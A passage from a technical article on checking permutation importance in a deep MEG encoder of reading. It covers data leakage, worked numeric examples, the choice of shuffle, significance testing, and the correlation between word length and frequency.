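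The reading test does not apply directly to such a network. Word length is part of what a decoder has to infer, so there is no length input to shuffle. An analyst could shuffle the signal from one sensor or one time period, and might find that the decoder relies on the signal at 150 ms. But that would not show whether the decoder used the signal to detect the word's length, its letters or something else.

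*Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024), the preprint of the study by d'Ascoli and colleagues, reports that the decoder's predictions captured word length and even individual letters, especially when people were reading. Recordings of this kind therefore contain information about word length that a nonlinear network can extract.

Deep encoders exist too, but the best-known recent one, TRIBE v2, predicts fMRI. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which changes over seconds, so it can't separate a response at 150 ms from one at 400 ms. The DRE remains a useful test case because it combines a deep network, millisecond timing and word features that an analyst can shuffle.

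### Checks before scoring

The correlation could average 0.20 even if the network fails completely at the sensors and times where the specification expects an effect. Someone running the test should therefore check accuracy at the back of the head from 100 to 200 ms, and at the left front and side around 400 ms. Each reader has about 535 test words, and a correlation over that many unrelated pairs varies by about 0.04 by chance, so a value of 0.06 in one reader is weak evidence that the network predicts that reader's recordings. Averaging over 99 readers reduces the chance variation to about 0.004, or somewhat more if the readers' results are not independent. One can estimate this variation from the data by repeatedly pairing each prediction with the recording of a different word from the same reader and recomputing the correlation.

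Even a correlation well above chance might come entirely from earlier MEG, so the version trained without it is a better check. If that version predicts the signal in both places, the word features contain enough information to predict it. If it fails at the left front around 400 ms, we can learn little about permutation importance from a missing frequency effect in the full DRE.

The analyst also has to make sure that no word sequence appears in both the training and test data. Separating the sequences within each reader isn't enough, because different readers saw the same ones. Schoffelen and colleagues used 360 sentences, and each reader saw 240 of them in the MEG scanner, half intact and half scrambled, so an average of about 33 readers saw each sentence intact. If an analyst randomly assigned 70% of each reader's sequences to training, the chance that a sentence in one reader's test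 data was missing from the training data of all 32 others who saw it intact would be 0.3³², which is practically zero.

Such an overlap could inflate the importance scores as well as the accuracy. The words *Het aardige vrouwtje gaf Henk* have 3, 7, 8, 3 and 4 letters. Together with the word frequencies, that pattern is probably enough to identify the sentence. A network could therefore learn other readers' average response to the sentence, including the response to its meaning and grammar. Shuffling word length would destroy the pattern and make the predictions worse. The importance score for length would then reflect what the network had memorised about the sentence rather than how the brain responds to long words.

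*Temporal shortcuts confound non-invasive auditory language decoding and motivate shortcut-free evaluation* (2026), which deals with spoken language, addresses this by using a hash function to turn each sentence's identity into a number, which determines whether the sentence goes into the training, validation or test set. The same sentence always gets the same number, so it ends up in the same set for everyone who heard it.

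In the Dutch recordings, some participants read sentences intact that others read scrambled, as Huizeling and colleagues explain. Hashing the words in the order shown could therefore put the two versions of a sentence in different sets. Sorting the words alphabetically before hashing would keep the versions together. The analyst would also have to convert the text to lower case and remove full stops, because only the intact sentences began with a capital and ended with a full stop.

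Keeping each sequence whole also prevents some of the same brain data from ending up in two sets, which would happen if neighbouring words were separated, because their segments overlap in time. The 70, 10 and 20% proportions don't show whether sequences were kept whole, so anyone judging the published network should check how the code assigns them to the three sets.

Individual words will still recur, particularly articles and prepositions. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* aims for accuracy on unseen text but not on unseen words. For the reading test, the accuracy check would be worth repeating on words that never occur in the training data. A network that had memorised the responses to particular words would do worse on these than one that had learned a general effect of word length or frequency.

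The remaining check is whether the results hold when the network is retrained. Training starts from random weights, and two runs can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Since long words tend to be rare, one network might rely on length and another on frequency, so their importance scores could disagree even if each score was faithful to its own network. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* trained its decoders on five different splits of the data and repeated all its controls for each one. The same approach would suit the DRE, with new random starting weights each time. Fixing the random seed makes one run repeatable but does not show how much other runs would differ. If accuracy in either window changes a lot between runs, the analyst should score several networks and report the spread, because a single network could pass or fail by luck.

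## Computing permutation importance and comparing it with the expected effects

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, models that average the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random sample of the data, so the examples outside that sample can test it. Breiman shuffled one feature among those examples and measured how much worse the predictions became. Analysts have since applied the procedure to models of every kind. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, write the score of feature *j* as

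$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here *yᵢ* is the true outcome for example *i*, *f* is the trained model, and *L* is a loss, such as squared error, that is larger for worse predictions. The input *xᵢ* has its original feature values, and *xᵢ* with the superscript *π,j* is the same input with the value of feature *j* taken from the shuffled column.

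*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead divides the loss after shuffling by the loss before, so a ratio of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the feature. For MEG, this ratio would stay very close to 1 even for features the model relies on, because most of the loss comes from noise that no feature could predict.

Chehab and colleagues used a correlation in place of a loss:

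$$\Delta R_j = R - R_j$$

*R* is the correlation between the predicted and recorded signals, and *Rⱼ* is the same correlation after shuffling feature *j*. Importance is *R* − *Rⱼ* for correlation, but the order of subtraction is reversed for a loss, where lower is better, so a useful feature scores above zero either way. Some software uses a different convention. The pseudocode in *Feature Permutation*, a documentation page for the explanation library Captum, subtracts the error after shuffling from the error before, so a useful feature scores below zero.

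### The steps for one sensor and one moment

Suppose an analyst wants to know how much the network relies on word length at one sensor at the back of the head, 150 ms after word onset, for one reader.

1. Take the trained network and the reader's test words, about 535 of them. Leave the network unchanged from here on.
2. Run the network on every word and keep its prediction for that sensor at 150 ms.
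3. Correlate the 535 predictions with the 535 recorded values. The result is *R*.
4. Shuffle the lengths among the words, so that *papegaai* might get the 3 that belongs to *zak*. Leave the frequencies, the markers for first and last words, the earlier MEG and the reader's vector as they were.
5. Run the network again and correlate the new predictions with the same recorded values. The result is *Rⱼ*.
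6. Subtract *Rⱼ* from *R*.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with new shuffles and average the differences.

All 535 values come from the same reader and the same moment after onset. The part of the brain's response that is the same for every word is therefore a constant, which doesn't affect the correlation. To get a high *R* here, a network has to predict how the response differs from word to word, not just the average response.

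Computing importance at every sensor and time point takes no more runs than computing it at one, because each run of the network predicts them all. A segment lasts 2.5 seconds, or 300 time points. The first 40 are the MEG input, which leaves 260 to predict at 273 sensors, or 70,980 scores per reader for each feature. The analyst passes about 53,000 test segments through the network 21 times, once with the real values and five times with each of the four features shuffled. This takes about 1.1 million runs and no retraining.

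### What a linear model should score

In a linear model the weights are visible, so one can work out what the score ought to be. Hooker and Mentch prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the score per example, averaged over all possible shuffles, is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance:

$$\frac{E[VI_j]}{N}=2\,b_j^2\,s_j^2$$

Here *bⱼ* is the coefficient of feature *j*, *sⱼ²* is the variance of that feature, and *N* is the number of examples. The factor of two appears because shuffling changes each prediction by the coefficient times the difference between two randomly paired values, which has twice the variance of a single value. The model's original errors contribute nothing because least squares leaves them uncorrelated with every feature, exactly in the data used for fitting and approximately in new data.

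Because of the variance in this formula, the score depends on the words in the experiment as well as on the response to each extra letter. For instance, recomputing the scores on only nouns, adjectives and verbs removes most of the very short and very common words. This could lower both scores even if the network responds to the remaining words exactly as before.

For a worked example, suppose that the signal at one sensor and moment has variance 1. Length and frequency are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a linear model has correctly learned a weight of 0.06 for length and −0.04 for frequency. The variance of its predictions is 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.0052. Their covariance with the signal is also 0.0052, so

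$$R=\frac{0.0052}{\sqrt{0.0052}}\approx 0.072$$

Shuffling length doesn't change the variance of the predictions, but only frequency still contributes to the covariance, which drops to 0.0016. The correlation falls to 0.0016/√0.0052, or 0.022, so ΔR is 0.050. The same calculation for frequency gives a ΔR of 0.022.

| Shuffled feature | Weight | Rise in mean squared error | Correlation after shuffling | ΔR |
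|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.06 | 0.0072 | 0.022 | 0.050 |
| Frequency | −0.04 | 0.0032 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

The weight for length is 1.5 times as large as the weight for frequency, but its score is 2.25 times as large, because the score is proportional to the square of the weight. Maps of ΔR therefore exaggerate the contrast between strong and weak effects, and their peaks look sharper than those in maps of the weights. The ratio that Fisher and colleagues use would be 1.007 for length, and few people would recognise from that value that length is the stronger of two real effects.

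### Correlation or squared error

In this example ΔR equals the squared weight divided by *R*, so a word effect of fixed size gets a lower score in a network that also receives earlier MEG. The two imaginary networks compared earlier both predicted a word effect worth 0.6% of the variance, but one had an *R* of 0.20 and a ΔR of 0.03, while the other had 0.077 for both. Squared error would rise by 0.012 in both networks, and the product of *R* and ΔR is 0.006 in both. An analyst who wants to compare 150 ms with 400 ms, or one model with another, should report either the rise in squared error or this product next to ΔR. The product is only exact when the features' contributions are independent, add up, and have the right size.

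Squared error has its own drawbacks. Sensors with stronger signals get higher importance scores unless the analyst first scales all sensors to the same variance. The scores also depend on the size of the predictions. If a network got the pattern across words right but made every prediction half as large as it should be, its squared-error importance would be halved, while its ΔR would stay the same. Correlation is a sensible choice for mapping when and where an effect occurs.

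Neither version requires the model to be linear. Suppose the network's prediction is 0.06 × length × frequency, with both features standardised and independent as before. *R* is 0.06, and shuffling either feature reduces it to zero, so each feature gets a ΔR of 0.06. The two add up to twice *R*, whereas in the linear example they added up to exactly *R*. A sum well above *R* can therefore indicate that the network uses an interaction between features, although the correlation between real word lengths and frequencies also shifts the sum.

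Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on a small neural network with 20 hidden units, using 2,000 simulated examples with ten features of known weight. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly in the network, a random forest and a linear model. The ranking was wrong in the network and the forest when two features were strongly correlated. This is some evidence that the method can work on a nonlinear model, but the data were easy because the true relation was linear and the features accounted for about 80 times as much variance as the noise. In the reading recordings, the noise has about 100 times the variance of the response.

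### Using a feature and using it well

Breiman's original procedure tested each tree on examples it had not learned from, and Chehab and colleagues likewise computed *R* on held-out words. Analysts of other models use either training or test data, as Hooker and Mentch note, and the choice changes what the score means.

Suppose a network has a correct weight of −0.04 on frequency and a weight of 0.06 on a random number attached to each word, which happened to fit the noise in training. Shuffling the random number lowers the correlation on the training words. On new words, the random number doesn't help prediction, so shuffling it gives a ΔR of zero on average, even though the network uses it more than it uses frequency.

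Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that if the loss is squared error and the model predicts perfectly, permutation importance equals the average squared change in the model's predictions when the feature is shuffled. No network predicts MEG perfectly, but the equality also holds on average for a network that has learned the true mean response to each combination of inputs, because the remaining noise is unrelated to the shuffle. A gap between the two quantities therefore suggests that the network has not learned the true mean response. In the example with the random number, shuffling the number changes the predictions by 0.0072 in mean square but leaves the error unchanged, so the network uses the number without predicting more accurately.

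ΔR on held-out words can be negative. Fisher and colleagues mention a model whose predictions rise with a feature when the outcome actually falls with it, so scrambling the feature improves the predictions. To assess faithfulness, the analyst should therefore save the change in predictions along with ΔR, which requires no extra runs. For the comparison with known brain responses, ΔR on held-out words is the better score, because an effect that exists only in the training noise should not count.

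### Which words exchange their lengths

Analysts often let their software determine which words are shuffled together. Captum shuffles within a batch, the group of examples that the network processes together. If a batch contains consecutive words, the shuffle mostly exchanges word lengths within a sentence. In the sentence about the parrot, seven of the 14 words have three letters, so about a third of the words would keep the same length after a shuffle within the sentence.

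This matters less than it seems, because short words are common everywhere and a shuffle across all sentences often has the same result. If the 14 words were a random draw from the whole set, shuffling within them would lower the squared-error score by one fourteenth, or 7%. At the extreme, nothing can move in a batch of one word, so every feature scores zero. Shuffling lengths between readers as well makes little difference, since all the readers saw words of similar lengths.

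A new word arrives about every 650 ms on average, so a 2.5-second segment contains the end of the previous word, the target word at 0 ms, and about three later words. Sood and Craven, in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, point out that many explanation methods are made for features that don't vary over time, and propose a permutation method for models whose inputs do. In the reading test, the analyst can shuffle the length of the target word alone or the lengths of all the words in the segment.

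If every word's length is shuffled, the score at 150 ms also includes whatever the network gets from the previous word's length. With a weight of 0.02 for the previous word and 0.06 for the target, and independent lengths, squared error would rise by 0.0080 instead of 0.0072. This difference is small, but it becomes large after the next word appears at 600 ms. The response to that word's length should come about 150 ms later, so a map based on shuffling every word should have a second, somewhat blurred peak for length at around 800 ms. Shuffling only the target's length should produce no second peak, or only a weak one due to what that length reveals about the next word's timing.

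For the reading test it is better to shuffle only the target, because the expected effects describe the response to one word. Chehab and colleagues say that they shuffle the feature across words, which could mean either procedure. The peaks they report fall at 150 and 400 ms, before the next word can appear, so the choice of procedure should hardly affect them.

### The length that remains on the screen

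The network receives word length as a pulse whose height is the number of letters and whose width is the time the word stays on the screen, which also depends largely on the number of letters. Shuffling "word length" can therefore mean two things. In the earlier example, *papegaai* has eight letters and stays on for 58 time points, and *zak* has three and stays on for 36.

| What the analyst moves | Length input for *papegaai* when it gets the value of *zak* | Frequency input for *papegaai* | Problem after 300 ms |
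|---|---|---|---|
| The number only | 3, for 58 points | On for 58 points | The display time still reveals that the word is long |
| The whole pulse | 3, for 36 points | On for 58 points | The inputs disagree about when the word disappears |

If only the length values are permuted, display time still carries some information about length. The two have a correlation of 0.88 in these recordings, so a linear model could explain about 77% of the variance in length from display time. A network that has learned to use display time in this way would predict almost as well with the wrong length values, and length would get too low an importance score.

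Moving the whole pulse doesn't stop the leak, because the other inputs still have the original width. It may also make the network predict a response to the word's disappearance at the wrong time, and the resulting loss of accuracy counts as importance for whichever feature the analyst shuffled. For frequency, this could produce a false peak, because a word that seems to vanish at 300 ms should affect the predicted signal from about 350 ms, inside the window where the specification expects the frequency effect.

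Neither problem affects the score for length at 150 ms. A false peak for frequency should be strongest at the back of the head. The analyst could also avoid the mismatch by swapping values only between words with the same display time, a simple form of conditional permutation.

The instructions published as *deepmeg recurrent encoder* don't show which version the researchers used. They include commands to train the DRE and its reduced versions, but none to compute the importance scores. One command for the linear models has an unexplained "shuffle" option. Anyone judging the published maps should therefore check in the source code whether the researchers moved the numbers or the whole pulses, and whether neighbouring words moved too. Someone running a new test should move only the target word's number and report this.

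### How many shuffles

*Permutation importance*, the documentation for another software library, ELI5, gives a default of five shuffles per feature. In the worked example, more would hardly help, because extra shuffles don't reduce the error from having only 535 test words. For the length score in one reader, that error has a standard deviation of about 0.036, and a single shuffle adds chance variation of the same size. The combined standard deviation is 0.051, about as large as the true score of 0.050.

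Averaging over five shuffles reduces the total standard error to 0.039, and an unlimited number would reduce it only to 0.036. The remaining error comes from the sample of words, and only more words or more readers can reduce it. With five shuffles, the standard error of the average over 99 independent readers would be about 0.004.

An analyst can also avoid random shuffles. Fisher and colleagues define the shuffled loss as an average over pairs of examples, with the feature from one and everything else from the other. For one reader that would take 535 × 534, or about 286,000, runs. Because word length has few different values, an analyst can instead run each word once with every length that occurs and weight the squared errors by how common each length is. This gives nearly the same average in perhaps 15 runs per word. Frequency has too many different values for this shortcut.

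### Testing the scores across readers

At each sensor and moment there are 99 scores, one per reader. Chehab and colleagues tested them with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether values tend to lie on one side of zero. The test ranks the readers from 1 to 99 by the size of their score, ignoring the sign, and adds up the ranks of those with positive scores. All 99 ranks add up to 4,950, so if the feature had no importance and chance scores were as likely to be negative as positive, the ranks of the positive scores would add up to about 2,475, with a standard deviation of about 290. Because the test uses ranks, a reader with an enormous score counts only slightly more than the reader ranked just below.

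A map contains 70,980 such tests. At the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05, about 3,500 of them would come out significant even if the network ignored the feature completely. The researchers therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false results among the significant ones. The standard procedure sorts the *p*-values from small to large and finds the last one that satisfies

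$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{m}\,q$$

where *k* is its place in the order, *m* is the number of tests and *q* is the share of false results one will accept. That result and all those before it count as significant. With *q* = 0.05, a map with a single significant point would need a *p*-value below 0.0000007 there. A map with 10,000 significant points would have a threshold of about 0.007, and up to 500 of the points could be expected to be false. Neighbouring sensors and moments resemble each other, so false points can form a convincing patch. An isolated patch outside the expected windows isn't necessarily a discovery.

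A significant score can also be tiny. Take a network with an *R* of 0.20 and a word feature with a weight of 0.02. The feature explains 0.04% of the variance in the signal, and its ΔR is 0.002, or 1% of the network's accuracy. Because the feature contributes so little to the prediction, shuffling it also causes little chance variation, about 0.005 per reader with five shuffles and 0.0005 for the average of 99 readers, which puts the score four standard errors above zero. A published map should therefore show the size of ΔR as well as its significance, preferably next to *R* at the same place.

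The *p*-values describe variation between readers for a single trained network. All 99 scores come from that network, so a quirk of its training affects every reader's score. Retraining the network tests for this problem. The readers also saw many of the same sentences, so a few long words with an unusually strong effect on the brain, perhaps because of their meaning, would raise the score for word length in many people. Recomputing the scores on different halves of the sentences tests for this.

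The tests also don't measure how precisely the map locates a peak. To estimate this, the analyst can draw 99 readers at random from the group, allowing repeats, find the peak of their average, and repeat this a thousand times. If the peak for frequency stayed between 380 and 420 ms, it would be well inside the specified window. A range of 250 to 550 ms would make a peak near 400 ms much weaker evidence of a match with the expected effect.

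### The published maps against the specification

In the DRE, the importance of word length peaked at about 150 ms over the back of the head. The importance of frequency peaked at about 400 ms at sensors over the frontal and temporal lobes. Chehab and colleagues found higher scores on the left than on the right, with *p* < 10⁻¹⁰ for the frontal sensors and *p* < 10⁻¹² for the temporal ones.

| Specified result | Published result | Verdict |
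|---|---|---|
| Length peaks at 100–200 ms at the back of the head | Peak at about 150 ms at the back | Pass |
| Frequency peaks within 100 ms of 400 ms at the left front and side | Peak at about 400 ms over frontal and temporal lobes, stronger on the left | Pass |
| Frequency is no weaker on the left than on the right | Clearly stronger on the left | Pass |
| Both are close to zero before 50 ms | The reported peaks don't answer this | Check the start of the map |

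The difference between left and right is the most precise of these results. If its *p*-values come from the same kind of test across readers, the readers with the opposite pattern can account for only about 9% of the total ranks at the temporal sensors and 13% at the frontal ones. So the difference is consistent between people, although a *p*-value doesn't measure its size. An alternative explanation is that the sensors picked up the signal better on the left, for instance because people's heads rested closer to them on that side. In that case, the effect of length should also be stronger on the left, which is easy to check.

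Timing alone is weaker evidence than the contrast between length and frequency, which is less likely to arise by chance. Written words in general evoke strong responses at around 150 to 200 ms and again at around 400 ms, so a score that only reflected how well the network predicts differences between words might peak at either time. An analyst could test the contrast directly in each reader by subtracting the frequency score from the length score, at the back at 150 ms and at the left front at 400 ms. The first difference should be larger than the second. Subtracting cancels anything that raises both scores equally at one of these places. Each reader also contributes a single number, the first difference minus the second, so the correction for 70,980 tests is unnecessary.

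### Agreement with the linear model

Chehab and colleagues found the same pattern in the linear TRF, with an early effect of length at the back and a later effect of frequency at the front and side. This agreement makes it unlikely that the peak at 400 ms is an artefact of falling accuracy in the DRE. If the DRE's *R* fell from 0.25 at 200 ms to 0.20 at 400 ms as its last MEG input got older, a frequency effect of constant size would score a quarter higher at 400 ms, producing a false late peak. The TRF receives no earlier MEG, so its accuracy doesn't fall for this reason.

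The analyst can also use the TRF to check the scoring script. Because the TRF's weights are available, the analyst can calculate what permutation importance should be at each sensor and moment and compare it with the script's output. This comparison would immediately reveal an error in aligning the words with the recordings or in the order of the sensors.

The agreement is much weaker evidence that permutation importance works on a *nonlinear* network. Both expected effects are simple differences between long and short or common and rare words, which a linear model can represent. If the DRE treats length and frequency almost linearly, its scores only had to recover what the TRF's weights already show. The DRE does behave nonlinearly in at least one respect, its use of the alpha rhythm before the word, but these maps don't test that.

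The analyst can measure how linear the DRE is by varying one word's length input from 1 to 12 letters, holding everything else fixed, and plotting the predicted signal at 150 ms. Repeating this for many words gives a set of curves, which Hooker and Mentch discuss as individual conditional expectation plots. They prove that in a linear model all the curves are parallel straight lines. If the DRE's curves look like this over the range of real word lengths, the reading test has checked permutation importance on a deep network that is behaving linearly. If they bend or cross, the peaks are better evidence that the method can handle nonlinearity.

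Agreement between two models is limited evidence of a feature's importance. Fisher and colleagues show that models with nearly the same accuracy can rely on different features, and they recommend reporting the highest and lowest importance that a feature has in any model that predicts almost as well as the best one. In noisy data, a very large number of models can predict that well. The mean correlations of 0.20 for the DRE and 0.064 for the TRF correspond to squared errors of roughly 0.96 and 0.996 on a signal with variance 1, a difference of less than 4%. Many other models would have errors between these two values, and Fisher and colleagues describe computing the full range of importance for neural networks as an open problem. Two models can also make the same mistake when they learn from the same recordings, with the same display times and correlated features.

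A further test would be most useful where the two models disagree. Suppose the brain responded more strongly to words of average length than to very short or very long ones. A linear weight for length could then be zero, while the DRE could learn the curve and permutation importance would detect it. The analyst could check whether the curve is real by averaging the recorded responses to short, medium and long words separately. If it is, this would show that permutation importance can detect an effect in a deep network that the linear model missed, which the published agreement between the models cannot show.

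## Handling the correlation between word length and word frequency

Common words tend to be short. In the Dutch reading task, word length and the logarithm of word frequency have a correlation of −0.48, so a linear model could explain about 23% of the variance in length from log frequency alone. Plain permutation importance uses an unrestricted shuffle, which gives each word a length drawn at random from all the words, regardless of its frequency.

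The correlation between word length and word frequency can distort the permutation importance scores in two ways. The network has to make predictions for combinations of length and frequency that hardly ever occur. A feature with no effect on the brain can also get a positive score because it is correlated with one that does.

### Long words as common as *het*

*Het* (the) has three letters and is one of the most common words in Dutch. If the shuffle gives it the eight letters of *papegaai*, the network has to predict the response to an eight-letter word as common as *het*. No such word exists, so the training data doesn't show what the prediction should be. Predicting for combinations of feature values that were rare or absent in training is called extrapolation. The analyst still compares the prediction with the real recording for *het*, so if the network extrapolates wildly, length looks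 more important.

Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features, five with a coefficient of 1 and the others with coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When two of the features with a coefficient of 1 had a correlation of 0.9, permutation importance in random forests and small neural networks ranked both above the other three with that coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. They attribute these errors to extrapolation. The order stayed correct in linear models because they apply the same weights outside the data as inside it.

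A smaller simulation shows how this happens. The outcome depended only on *x₁*, which had a correlation of 0.9 with *x₂*, and each model learned from 200 examples. Where there were training data, a random forest's predictions depended almost entirely on *x₁*. Elsewhere, each tree predicted the average outcome of the training examples that its splits happened to group with the new point, so the predictions also changed with *x₂*. A hundred neural networks trained on data of this kind disagreed much more about points far from the data than about points close to it.

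Later studies report better results for neural networks. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the simulation with ten features, the scores of the two correlated features rose in the random forest but stayed close to their values for independent features in the neural network. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, trained a network on 10,000 examples in which two features had a correlation of 0.9. The unrestricted shuffle ranked the features correctly for the network, but not for a random forest or boosted trees. With only 200 examples and an even stronger correlation, the scores were right on average over 100 networks but unreliable for individual networks. In the worst case, two features that should have scored about the same got 0.20 and 0.93.

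The correlation in the reading data is much weaker. For a rough estimate, suppose length and log frequency are jointly normal, and call a word unusual if it is more than one standard deviation above average in both. After an unrestricted shuffle, 2.5% of words are unusual, compared with 0.4% of real words, so the network has seen some unusual words. With a correlation of 0.9, the equivalent mismatch would occur naturally in about one in seven million examples, but the shuffle would still create it 2.5% of the time.

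The real words are less reassuring than this estimate. The 191,000 training segments come from many people reading the same 360 sentences, which contain only about 4,000 words, counting repeats. By the same estimate, about 17 of these words would be both unusually long and unusually common. None is both as long as *papegaai* and as common as *het*.

The recordings are also very noisy. In the simulations by Hooker and Mentch, more examples removed the ranking errors when the correlation was weak, but strongly correlated features still ranked too high even with 5,000 examples that had very little noise. A rough way to compare datasets is to multiply the number of examples by the ratio of explained to unexplained variance. This gives about 7,000 for Zhu and Apley's 200 examples, but only about 1,200 for the 191,000 reading segments if words explain 0.6% of the variance in the MEG signal. The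 weak correlation therefore protects against extrapolation better than the size of the dataset does.

### Credit for a feature with no effect

*Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023) proves that an unrestricted shuffle can give importance to a feature with no effect, even in a linear model. This happens because no model learns its weights perfectly. If a network gives length too little weight, it can partly compensate by using frequency, even if frequency itself has no effect, because common words tend to be short. Shuffling frequency then makes the predictions worse. Testing on more words doesn't help, since the network's weights no longer change.

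For two features with variance 1, their result says that the mean squared error rises by

$$2\,\hat w_F\,\rho\,(w_L-\hat w_L)$$

where *ŵ_F* is the weight the network learned for frequency, *ρ* is the correlation between the features, and *w_L* and *ŵ_L* are the true and learned weights for length.

Suppose the signal at one sensor and moment is 0.06 × length plus noise, and has variance 1. Frequency has no effect on the signal, but the network has learned 0.05 × length − 0.01 × frequency. If the correlation between length and frequency is −0.48, permuting frequency raises the squared error by 2 × (−0.01) × (−0.48) × 0.01, or 0.000096.

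The score used for the DRE is a fall in correlation, which takes a little more work. The variance of the network's predictions is

$$0.05^2+0.01^2+2(0.05)(-0.01)(-0.48)=0.00308$$

and their covariance with the signal is 0.06 × (0.05 + 0.01 × 0.48), or 0.003288. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives an *R* of 0.0592. After frequency is shuffled, the variance is 0.0026 and the covariance is 0.003, so the correlation is 0.0588. Frequency therefore gets a ΔR of about 0.0004.

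Training methods that keep weights small make this kind of error more likely. Chehab and colleagues fitted their linear models with a penalty on large weights. If such a penalty shrank the length weight in this example from 0.06 to 0.048, it would also give frequency a weight of about −0.005. They also stopped training the DRE when its error on the validation data began to rise, which often has a similar effect to a penalty.

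### Shuffling only what the other features do not predict

Conditional permutation deals with both problems by keeping the relation between the features. Chamma and colleagues use a version that works with any model. For word length, the steps are:

1. Train a second model to predict each word's length from its other features. Chamma and colleagues use a random forest for this.
2. Subtract the predicted length from the real one. The difference is the residual.
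3. Shuffle the residuals across words.
4. Add each word's new residual to its predicted length.
5. Run the original network with these new lengths, and measure how much its accuracy falls.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 and average the results.

Suppose the second model predicts 3.2 letters for *het*, 5.5 for *zak* and 6.5 for *papegaai*. Their residuals are −0.2, −2.5 and 1.5. If *het* gets *papegaai*'s residual, *zak* gets *het*'s and *papegaai* gets *zak*'s, the new lengths are 4.7 for *het*, 5.3 for *zak* and 4.0 for *papegaai*. *Het* is now longer than it was, but still much shorter than eight letters.

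In the example where frequency has no effect, the analyst would predict frequency from length and shuffle the residuals. The new frequencies have the same correlation with length as the old ones, so the variance of the network's predictions is still 0.00308. The covariance between the network's predictions and the signal also stays the same, because the signal depends only on length. Frequency therefore gets a score of zero, apart from chance variation in a finite sample.

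Chamma and colleagues tested both kinds of shuffle on deep networks trained on simulated data. One experiment used 300 examples and 100 features, arranged in ten blocks. Features in the same block had a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and only five features affected the outcome. As the correlation increased, the unrestricted shuffle led to too many irrelevant features being identified as important, while the conditional shuffle kept the false positive rate at the intended 5%. The two were almost equally good at ranking relevant features above irrelevant ones. An unrestricted shuffle may therefore rank features sensibly but still be unreliable for deciding whether a weak feature matters at all.

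In further tests with a correlation of 0.8, only the conditional shuffle kept false positives at 5% across five different kinds of relation between features and outcome. When Chamma and colleagues predicted people's age from the UK Biobank, a large health study, the conditional shuffle rejected 16 of the 66 brain measurements that the unrestricted shuffle had flagged. This fits the simulations, but it doesn't prove that those 16 were false positives.

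Borgonovo and colleagues show that shuffling residuals can create values outside the range of the data. In the earlier example, *het* gets a new length of 0.7 letters if it receives the residual of *zak*. They suggest first converting each feature to a normal distribution by rank, so that the shortest word gets the lowest value and the longest gets the highest. The residuals are then shuffled on this new scale, and the results are converted back to real lengths. They prove that the new data have the same distribution as the old if the converted features are jointly normal. Word length doesn't quite satisfy this condition, because many words have the same number of letters and the conversion has to order them arbitrarily.

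They also tried knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features with the same correlations as the originals. The analyst replaces a feature with its copy and measures how much worse the predictions become. As an example, they fitted a linear regression with interactions between features to Boston house prices. For the share of land zoned for large plots, an unrestricted shuffle raised the squared error by about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. The rise was 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with converted residuals. Both methods reduced the effect of extrapolation, but their results differed by a factor of 75, so the method is worth reporting along with the score.

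A simpler solution for the reading data is to sort one reader's 535 test words by frequency, divide them into 20 bands of about 27 words, and shuffle lengths only within each band. Each word then receives the actual letter count of a word with similar frequency. To score frequency, the analyst would shuffle it among words of the same length. First and last words should form separate groups, since the network also has markers for them. Some groups will be very small, so the analyst may need to pool words from several readers.

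### Training again without the feature

Another option is to remove the feature, train a new model and measure the loss in accuracy, which is called leave-out-and-refit importance. This avoids impossible words, because both models make predictions only for real ones. Huizeling and colleagues did something similar with these recordings when they compared linear models with and without frequency.

This method measures what a feature adds beyond what the model can learn from the other features. Hooker and Mentch give an example using random forests and hourly bike rentals. Temperature ranked high with the usual method of shuffling it without retraining the forest, but much lower when they trained a new forest on the shuffled data, which has much the same effect as removing the feature. The likely reason for the drop is that the dataset also includes the "feels like" temperature, which is nearly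 the same.

Refitting is slow because each feature needs its own training run. It can also miss real effects. In the benchmark by Chamma and colleagues, it controlled false positives but was poor at detecting features that mattered.

### Three scores for the same network

The differences are easier to see in a network that has learned the truth. Take the earlier example, in which the signal has variance 1 and the network has correctly learned a weight of 0.06 for length and −0.04 for frequency, but give the features their real correlation of −0.48. The variance of the network's predictions is

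$$0.06^2+0.04^2+2(0.06)(-0.04)(-0.48)=0.007504$$

Because the weights are correct, the covariance with the signal is the same number, and *R* is its square root, 0.0866.

An unrestricted shuffle, which permutes length without regard to frequency, removes the correlation between the two and lowers the variance of the predictions to 0.06² + 0.04² = 0.0052. Only the frequency term still covaries with the signal. Its covariance is 0.0016 from its own effect plus 0.001152 from its correlation with the real lengths, which totals 0.002752. The new correlation is 0.002752/√0.0052 = 0.0382, so ΔR for length is 0.048.

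A conditional shuffle permutes only the part of length that frequency does not predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.48², or about 0.77. The shuffle leaves the variance of the predictions at 0.007504 but reduces the covariance by 0.06² × 0.77, to 0.00473. The correlation is then 0.0546 and ΔR is 0.032.

A network retrained without word length would give word frequency a weight of −0.04 + 0.06 × (−0.48), or −0.0688. Its predictions would correlate with the signal at 0.0688, so removing length would lower the correlation by 0.018.

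The same steps give the scores for frequency. The last column below returns to the example where frequency has no effect.

| Method | What it measures | Length | Frequency | Frequency when it has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted shuffle | How much this network's accuracy depends on the feature | 0.048 | 0.021 | 0.0004 |
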